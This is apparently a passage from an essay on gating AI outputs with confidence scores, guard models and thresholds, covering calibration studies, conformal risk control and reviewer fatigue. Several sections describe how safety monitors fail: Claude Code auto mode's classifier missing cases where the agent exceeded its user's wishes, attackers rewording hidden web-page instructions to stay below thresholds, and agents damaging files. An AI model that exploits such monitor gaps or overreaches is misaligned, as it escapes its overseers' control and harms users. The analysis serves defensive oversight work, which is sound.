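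A reliability score can be estimated from how often a model's repeated answers agree, without using any numbers from the model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) defines self-consistency as the probability that another, independently generated answer to the same question will match the first. If seven of ten further answers match, the estimate is 0.7. Self-consistency is only a stand-in for correctness, because a model that makes the same mistake every time would score 1. Generating ten extra answers also takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

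Zollo and colleagues avoid most of that computation. They generate only two answers to each practice question and record whether they match. Isotonic regression then converts a score that takes little compute, such as the token probability, into an estimated rate of agreement, so each new question needs only one answer. They report much lower calibration error across nine reasoning models and five sets of questions, without anyone having to mark the practice answers as right or wrong.

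A classifier can also use the model's internal state, the numbers that the model computes at each token. Alves and Vermeersch fitted a logistic regression to the 2,304 numbers in the final layer at the last token to predict whether the answer is correct, and they call this classifier a confidence score head. It leaves the language model unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals and many graded answers, 74,873 in their case. For models whose internals are hidden, they trained similar classifiers on the text of the question, the answer and any accompanying passage.

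Guard models check a user's prompt or a model's response for harm rather than error. A guard model's score is usually the probability it assigns to the verdict "harmful". A high score means higher risk, as it does in hospital risk scores, so the gate blocks any prompt or response whose score reaches the threshold.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often badly calibrated and tended to be overconfident. They found that temperature scaling, a version of Platt scaling with only a slope, could correct much of the error. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that language models' confidence helped predict which of their answers were right.

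A year later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but lost much of that calibration in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Later studies have found similar effects. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities, and Zollo and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training made reasoning models overconfident.

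Further training can also make a model's stated confidence more useful for filtering. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence. The model's reasoning remained as accurate as before, but most of its remaining errors came with low confidence. A gate that blocks low-confidence outputs could catch those errors, though it would still release confident ones.

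### A calibrated score that released nothing

Alves and Vermeersch compared most of these scores as gates. They had Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions. Of these, 98.5% came from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. A program checked the model's answers against reference answers and graded 81% correct.

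They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers into ten bands by score. It averages the gaps between each band's average score and its share of correct answers, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They measured coverage by finding the threshold at which at least 90% or 95% of the released answers would be correct.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Released at 90% target | Released at 95% target |
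|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Classifier on text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% |

Stated confidence was among the best-calibrated scores, but it couldn't be used to release any answers at either target. It took only eight values across all 10,705 answers, and nearly all the answers had the same one. That value was fairly close to the share of answers that were correct, so the calibration error was small, but the score was almost as uninformative as giving every patient the base rate. Even among the answers with the highest stated confidence, fewer than 90% were correct, so no threshold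 could meet either target.

Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. With 81% of answers correct, it cannot exceed about 0.154. The classifier on the model's internal state reached 0.064, and the model's stated confidence reached only 0.012.

The judge's scores took only 13 distinct values. Its top group of about 50 answers was accurate enough for either target, but at every lower threshold fewer than 90% of the released answers were correct. The small number of distinct values only partly explains this result. The typed-decision model's scores varied continuously and matched the observed rates well, but it could release no more than 0.2% of answers at the 95% target because too many of its highest-scored answers were wrong.

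The classifier on the internal state, by contrast, ranked answers well but gave scores that were too low. One reason was that its training gave less weight to correct answers. Another was that each training question had one reference answer, while many test questions had several, which gave the model more ways to be marked correct. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against one reference each, the reliability term of the Brier score fell by about half. As with the competing definitions of sepsis, the score's measured performance depended on how the outcome was defined.

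Platt scaling cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and brought every other score's error down to 0.02 or less. But it does not change the order of the answers, so stated confidence still could not be used to release any of them.

At the 95% target, the classifier's gate would release about 6,210 of every 10,000 answers, and about 310 of those would be wrong. Reviewers would get the other 3,790, of which 43% would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. They would see most of the errors while reading about 38% of the answers.

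The classifier's advantage comes partly from training on graded examples, which stated confidence, the judge and the typed-decision model did not have. But the text classifiers were trained on the same examples and released at most 22.7%, which suggests the internal state contains information that the text does not.

### The same gate on unfamiliar questions

All those results come from the kinds of questions the classifiers were trained on. Alves and Vermeersch then tested the same scores, without refitting, on 8,724 questions from six other datasets. The language model answered only 65% of these correctly.

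The classifier on the internal state still ranked answers better than any other score, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold still at 0.5, the share of released answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%, so an institution that had accepted a 5% error rate would have had a 12% error rate.

Alves and Vermeersch say that their data cannot separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of a shift in the scores, but Bayes' rule allows a rough estimate. On the original questions, the gate released 76% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. With the same ratio and a base rate of 65%, about 89% of the released answers would be correct. The lower base rate can therefore explain nearly all of the fall to 88%. The same kind of threshold drift occurs in a hospital when a condition becomes rarer.

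The scores had also shifted, which mainly reduced coverage. The gate now released 63% of the correct answers, down from 76%, and only 21% on one dataset of textbook questions.

Choosing the best threshold for the new questions, using their graded answers, restored the accuracy but not the coverage. The classifier could release only 20.7% of answers at the 95% target, compared with 62.1% before, and no other score allowed more than 0.4%. To reach 95%, a gate has to multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 4.5 when the base rate is 81%, and by about 10 when it is 65%. By a similar calculation, the lower base rate alone would have brought coverage below about 32%, and weaker ranking of the answers presumably accounts for the rest.

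A threshold can miss its target even on familiar questions if the sample used to choose it was too favourable. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing each threshold on nine-tenths of the original answers and testing it on the remaining tenth. The internal-state classifier still met its targets. But one of the text classifiers, with a threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

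The study has serious limits. It used one small model both to answer the questions and to judge the answers, and a larger model might judge much better. Almost all the original questions came from one reading test. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier (0.66 against 0.62), but the sample was too small to show which was better. The study left out agreement between repeated answers because of its cost. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and paid for the study. They have not released their code.

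### Gates with only a few settings

Stated confidence also takes few distinct values in larger models. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, on three sets of yes-or-no questions. They excluded two combinations of model and question set because too many responses were unreadable, which left 25.

Stated confidence ranked the answers well in most of them, which suggests that the small model was a major reason it nearly failed in the Egen AI study. But it had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of six, and in the median case 58% of the answers shared the most common level. Sun and colleagues call this the score granularity gap. If 58% of answers have the same score, a gate has to release all of them or none. If reviewers can handle 30% of the answers, one threshold may send them 10% and the next 68%.

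Asking the model for more decimal places did not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, the ranking got worse in all six cases they tried, and much worse in one. Adding random noise also creates new score values, but it left coverage unchanged in 17 of 18 cases. A finer score is useful only if the extra detail reflects something about the answer.

Asking ten different questions about each case and combining the responses with logistic regression raised the median number of score levels from 6 to 228, at ten times the cost. The ranking improved less often, beating stated confidence in 4 of the 25 combinations when the questions covered separate parts of the task and in 9 when they reworded the original question. The gains were mostly in weaker models. For models that were more than 90% accurate, combining responses tended to make the ranking worse.

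Token probabilities were a cheaper source of detail for the two models that provided them, but between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99. An operator who can set the threshold only in steps of 0.005 cannot separate most of those answers. Temperature scaling spread the scores out and, for GPT-4o-mini, raised coverage at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%. An operator who could set the threshold to any value would have had the same coverage without temperature scaling.

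Newer models may offer finer scores. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) compares models that estimate facts about road accidents from police reports. Two frontier models (the most capable available) gave 79 and 87 distinct values across 2,465 estimates. The model with 79 values was by far the better calibrated, with an error of 0.0027, while the other overstated how often the facts were true. A model can therefore be well calibrated with a limited set of values, though it may not offer a useful range of thresholds.

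### Confidence in frontier models

Results for the same model can depend heavily on how researchers ask for its confidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a good example.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions included spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from books, and details such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

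This ranking partly reflects accuracy, because the Brier score depends on how many answers are right as well as on calibration. But a model that always gave its true average accuracy as its confidence could not score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, must have been badly miscalibrated.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 20 models on 524 questions each. After every answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, giving a four-level score. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers. Of those, 94.3% were correct, compared with 94.4% of the answers it withdrew, so its choices were useless for filtering out wrong answers.

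The study tested a screen for such failures, adapted from the checks psychologists use to spot invalid responses to personality questionnaires. The screen classified 14 models as valid, three as indeterminate and three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, as invalid. Cacioli then simulated a gate that released the most confident answers first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the valid models, accuracy rose from 92.7% for all answers to 98.7% for the most confident 30%. The average AUROC of the valid models was a modest 0.62, partly because a four-level score can't separate answers finely.

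DeepSeek-R1, also classified as invalid, was right 85.3% of the time overall but only 11.3% of the time on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence, so a gate based on that confidence would fail badly. Its AUROC was 0.03. Reversing the score would raise that to 0.97, far above any other model in the study, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones well, but in the wrong direction. The model may have answered the keep-or-withdraw question as if the options were swapped. An operator who graded even a few dozen outputs before switching on the gate would have noticed the problem.

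Cacioli worked alone and used the same questions to classify the models and to test the gate. When he classified the models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, the difference between valid and invalid models was smaller but still clear. This result does not show whether the screen would work with other questions or another way of asking. The contrasting 0-to-100 results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are a reason for doubt, although that test also used harder questions.

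Many companies report calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which helped create the test, calculates the error from the gaps between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy. It uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight by squaring them before averaging. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported errors above 70% for every model when they introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A later copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6.

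Much of this apparent progress in calibration could come from better answers. The test's creators rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, so even moderate confidence would have been too high at first. If a model always states 90% confidence, its error is 80 points when it gets 10% of the questions right and 50 points when it gets 40% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% right, so stating 96% confidence for every answer would have produced the same error of 50 points.

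Corrections to the test support this explanation. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after reviewers revised faulty questions and answers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy across the full test rose by about 8 points and its calibration error fell by 7. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose by 30 points and calibration error fell by 29. This would be expected if the model's stated confidence was high throughout and hardly changed. Errors in the answer key also caused some of the model's apparent overconfidence.

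A model could have a low calibration error on this test and still make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that invents every answer and states 0% confidence each time has zero calibration error.

A more recent model was still very overconfident on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated its probability of settling each one before attempting it. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear, flawed or already solved, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%.

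The stated probabilities were much better at ranking the problems (AUROC 0.71) than at predicting the success rate. Among the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75%, the model solved four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). The probabilities could therefore help a mathematician decide which problem to try first, but a threshold of 75% would not give a success rate close to 75%. With only nine successes, the size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The probabilities were also forecasts made before the model attempted the problems, and these may be harder to get right than scores for finished answers.

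### Guard models

Guard models have had similar problems with calibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that existing guards were overconfident and several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging models' responses (MD-Judge).

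More recent results depend on the type of guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that returns only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values had almost no effect on its decisions.

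A service that blocks many harmless messages will drive away its users, so operators allow very few false positives. When the researchers limited false positives to 1% of harmless content, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. A guard that had caught 90% of harmful content, for example, would then catch about 9%. The researchers were introducing a fast guard of their own, so they had an interest in this result. But the cause is the same as with stated confidence. When the reasoning guard gives thousands of messages the same score, a threshold cannot separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

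## How far the clinical lessons apply to filtering AI outputs

Reliability scores and guard models share many of the statistical faults of clinical scores. But the trouble in hospitals also came from rare outcomes, busy staff and changing patients, so AI gates will repeat it only if their circumstances are similar. The argument that they will goes like this:

1. An AI gate acts when a score crosses a threshold.
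2. The operator chose that threshold on different outputs from the ones the gate now sorts.
3. The failures it looks for are rare, or their rate changes.
4. The outputs it holds back go to people with limited attention.
5. Nobody sees the errors it releases.
6. So most of what it holds back will be fine, its error rate will drift, reviewers will stop looking closely, and the operator won't find out.

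The conclusion is plausible for a gate that meets all five premises, but many AI gates meet only some of them.

### Thresholds, tests and labels

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask the user before running a command, but in its newer auto mode a classifier decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. A slower pass, which writes out its reasoning, reconsiders only the flagged actions and reduced the figure to 0.4%. However, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A nurse who rechecks alarms likewise screens out false ones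 but misses some real ones. Because no person reviews the action first, the two stages together are a sole trigger, although the first filter alone is not.

The operator of an AI output filter, like a hospital, has to set the threshold using past data, but the operator's data can go out of date faster than a hospital's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares coding agents, notes that OpenAI released a new version of one of the tested safeguards within weeks.

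Rechecking can take much less time and effort than in a hospital, though. Alves and Vermeersch put nearly 99,000 questions through their model in six hours on a single graphics processor, and a program graded the answers. A hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes. This advantage disappears when a program can't grade the outputs. Reading questions have reference answers and software often comes with tests, but a qualified person has to assess a legal opinion.

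Developers can also create examples of the failure they want to detect, which hospitals cannot do with sepsis. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases. The two sets contain different kinds of failure, but a developer with only the artificial cases could easily have overestimated the classifier. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

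### How rare is the failure?

A gate for wrong answers and a gate for dangerous ones can get very different results from equally good scores. The table applies the hypothetical hospital's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 88% to 10,000 AI outputs. In the first column, 19% of outputs are wrong, as in Alves and Vermeersch's main test. In the second column, 0.1% are dangerous.

| Per 10,000 outputs | 19% are wrong | 0.1% are dangerous |
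|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 1,900 | 10 |
| Bad outputs flagged | 1,140 | 6 |
| Good outputs flagged | 972 | 1,199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 0.5% |
| Bad outputs released | 760 | 4 |

The clinical problem of constant false alarms hardly arises when errors are common, because most flags are right. It does arise when failures are rare, because a reviewer then has to read about 200 flagged outputs to find one that is dangerous.

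A better score reduces false alarms, but most flags can still be false when failures are rare. Auto mode's classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of about 208, compared with 19 for eCARTv5 at Yale. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, falling to 2% if one in 10,000 were.

Whether that matters depends on how much harm the gate does by blocking good outputs and by releasing bad ones. In the first column, it blocks 972 good outputs to stop 1,140 wrong ones, so it is worth using if releasing a wrong output does at least 0.85 times as much harm as blocking a good one. In the second, it blocks 1,199 good outputs to stop six dangerous ones, so releasing a dangerous output would have to do about 200 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Instructions for a weapon could easily do that much harm,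 but a rude joke is unlikely to.

An error that gets through also does less harm if someone can undo it. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check, because version control makes those edits easy to review.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports on a guard model called Jev, which scored users' prompts and then reviewed the answers to prompts with middling scores. It blocked 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts only mentioned violence in fiction or sport. The review cut the number of harmful prompts that got an answer from 47 to 40 out of 720, but raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10 out of 250. About three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are presumably much rarer, mistaken blocks would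 far outnumber correct ones.

### Retries, tools and attackers

An AI system can replace a blocked output with a new one. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false positive typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. *Taming Variability* (2025) proposes a more general gate that can release an output, withhold it, regenerate it or send it to a person. Because retrying is easy, a needless block does less harm. This lowers p*, so the operator can block much more readily.

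Retries also give errors more chances to get through. Suppose the model always gets a certain question wrong, and the gate with 60% sensitivity checks each attempt independently. The gate would let one wrong answer through 40% of the time, but if the model is allowed up to three attempts, that rises to 78%.

Retrying held-back outputs increases the number of released errors, even if every new answer has the same 81% chance of being right. Without retries, the gate in the first column releases 760 wrong answers and holds back 2,112 outputs. If the system retries until an answer passes, all 10,000 questions get an answer, and about 960 of them are wrong.

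Tools can provide a second check whose errors are independent of the first. For example, when a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, auto mode first checks whether there are any. This adds a fact about the project that the command doesn't contain.

Unlike sepsis, attackers can adapt to stay below an alert threshold. Someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page, for example, can try many wordings and keep the ones that work. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With 72 distinct attacks, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model rather than against this gate. And Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts without auto mode, so the test provides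 little evidence about what the gate added.

Users also adapt to permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### How people review AI output

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Neither figure alone is evidence of fatigue, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex, but they may have rejected those plans as unsuitable rather than dangerous.

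An experiment in the later article gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Desensitization could explain this drop, but so could learned discounting, because the testers had seen dozens of harmless prompts by then.

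This result warrants some caution. Anthropic makes the product that did better, and the testers were working on someone else's project, so they had little to lose by approving. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click from the start.

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. Auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands and missed 116, and the testers caught only six of the ones it missed. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have stopped 943.

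Evidence from working programmers points in the same direction but allows more explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

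Yu and colleagues favour habituation because they would expect reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as closely. But comments often point out problems, so better code would also attract fewer of them. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. General tiredness is a poor explanation, because it should also have made reviewers more lenient with human authors.

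Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of this disregard may be justified, for example when the action is easy to undo. Ignorance of the danger is a less likely reason, because developers who knew of security or privacy problems skipped close review more often than those who didn't know. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

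A careful reviewer also needs an approval prompt that shows what the agent's action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. All 290 reports involve damage, so they can't show how often review prevents it.

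Review works much better when errors are common. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers often find mistakes in such drafts, which gives them a reason to keep looking. Omissions may be harder to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

Clinicians don't always use what an AI drafts for them, either. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and ignored the AI's draft in 42% of them. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only a quarter of all messages. The figures don't measure how many errors the clinicians caught.

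Showing reviewers the reliability score can mislead them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models were less accurate when they used words of certainty. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this by asking 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, with its stated confidence as the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials and 19% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the answer was probably wrong, as with DeepSeek-R1 in the previous section, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Participants got immediate feedback after every trial, and a reviewer who never finds out whether a decision was right can't learn this way.

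One company's experiment provides direct evidence that people catch fewer dangers after many permission prompts. None of these studies followed people who review answers held back by a reliability score, so alarm fatigue among those reviewers is inferred from studies of hospitals and coding. The inference is stronger for a queue in which 0.5% of outputs are bad than for the one in Alves and Vermeersch's test, where 43% were wrong.

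### Conformal risk control

Reviewers see only what the gate holds back, so the operator needs some other way to limit the errors it releases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the threshold that doesn't require a calibrated score. Applied to a gate, it has three steps:

1. Collect n outputs of the kind the gate will handle and label each one right or wrong.
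2. For each possible threshold, count the released errors, meaning the wrong outputs that score at or above it.
3. Choose the most permissive threshold at which (released errors + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the target.

With 1,000 labelled outputs and a target of 3%, the number of released errors plus one can be at most 30.03, so the gate may release at most 29 wrong outputs. The chance that the next output is both wrong and released is then at most 3%. *CORA* (2026) uses the same method to limit harmful actions by agents that operate mobile apps.

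This works because, if the next output comes from the same source as the 1,000 labelled ones, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the new output is itself a released error. Even then, at most 30 of the 1,001 are released errors, so the chance that the new output is one of them is at most 30/1,001, or just under 3%. The chosen threshold depends on which output is the new one, but it is never more permissive than the one the operator would choose with all 1,001 labels, and a stricter threshold never releases more errors.

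The 3% limit is on released errors as a share of all outputs. Up to 5% of released outputs may therefore be wrong if the gate releases 60% of all outputs, and up to 30% if it releases 10%. The guarantee is also an average over possible labelled samples and new outputs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An operator has only one labelled sample, and a gate that released 29 errors in that sample could easily have a true rate of 2% or 4%.

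When dangerous outputs are rare, the operator needs a much lower target and far more labelled outputs. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator could release everything and still meet a 3% target. To halve the number of dangerous outputs released, the operator needs a target of 0.05% and at least 1,999 labelled outputs. A sample of that size would contain only about two dangerous outputs, and the gate would have to withhold both to satisfy the rule.

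Limiting the share of released outputs that are wrong requires a different method, because a stricter threshold can raise that share if the highest-scored outputs are wrong most often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, adding a safety margin to the observed error rate each time and stopping when the total exceeds the target. With 1,000 labelled outputs above the threshold and 90% confidence, the simplest margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate would have to be 1.1% or lower to support a 5% target. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, 51 to 80 passed at strict targets, depending on the type of margin.

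Kotte also gives the smallest share of outputs that any gate must hold back:

minimum held back = (overall error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If 19% of outputs are wrong and the target is an error rate of 5% among released outputs, a filter using a perfect score would still have to hold back 14.7% of all outputs. With the best score in the previous section, the filter held back 37.9%, so better ranking could reduce the share held back by at most 23.2 percentage points.

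These guarantees fail when the new outputs differ from the labelled ones. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The gate missed the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold as errors were found did not help with these abrupt changes, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. This adjustment requires someone to check released outputs.

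Retries can break the guarantee too. A stricter threshold might block a correct first answer and then release a wrong second one, so raising it could add errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail badly in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair they proposed, which for this gate would count a question as an error if the system would release a wrong answer at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. The repair restores the guarantee but may hold back many more outputs.

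### Is an imperfect filter better than none?

An AI gate with all these faults can still stop some errors that would otherwise get through. This justifies using it if those errors would do more harm than blocking good outputs does, and if the gate makes nothing else worse.

The answer also depends on what the filter replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. By its figures, the average tester, who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, would do much better with the classifier, while someone who catches more than 83% would do better without it.

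People may also stop checking answers once they know a filter is there. If they stop altogether, the filter reduces errors only if it catches a larger share than they did. Of the 1,900 wrong answers in the earlier table, the filter lets 760 through. If users had been catching half of the 1,900, they would have missed 950, so the filter is still an improvement. But if they had been catching 80%, they would have missed only 380, and relying on the filter alone would double the number of errors.

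A filter can also encourage people to use the AI more. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. More output offsets part of any gain in safety. If a filter halved the error rate and the operator doubled the output, the number of errors would stay the same.

### Running a gate

Because thresholds transfer badly, an operator should ask people who know the task to label a sample of its own recent outputs, then use those labels to choose the threshold. The operator should repeat this after any change to the model, its instructions or its users.

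The threshold also has to fit the time reviewers have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. The best gate in the previous section sent 3,790 of every 10,000 answers to reviewers. At three minutes each, that is about 190 hours of work, or one day's work for 32 people if each can read carefully for six hours. With 16 people, half of these answers would get no review, or all of them would get half the time. *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts from a mathematical model that reviewers will respond to a long queue by checking fewer drafts. The operator would do better to decide openly whether to hire reviewers, automate more checks, release more errors or produce fewer outputs.

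People should also check a random sample of released outputs, including those with high scores, as Alves and Vermeersch recommend. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the benefit of reviewing unflagged cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when staff also reviewed some unflagged ones.

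Random audits work for common errors. If 5% of released outputs are wrong, an audit of 200 will find about ten. Random audits are impractical for rare dangers, because the operator would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator can instead plant known dangerous outputs and count how many get past the gate and the reviewers.

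As with a hospital alarm, the operator should decide in advance what result will suspend the gate. With a 5% error target, the threshold might be 20 or more errors in an audit of 200 released outputs. If the true error rate were 5%, chance alone would produce that result in about one audit in 400. If the rate rose to 12%, as it did on unfamiliar questions in the previous section, a single audit would have a more than four in five chance of triggering a suspension. The operator can also monitor, without any labels, the share of outputs held back, and should run an extra audit if it changes suddenly.

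The rule must also cover what happens to outputs while the gate is off. When a hospital switches off an alarm, staff can return to their earlier routine for patient care. An AI service may have no earlier routine, and would then have to release everything, hold everything or send everything to human reviewers. Releasing everything may be the worst choice, since even a poor filter can be better than none. Outputs that could do serious harm should wait until someone has checked them.
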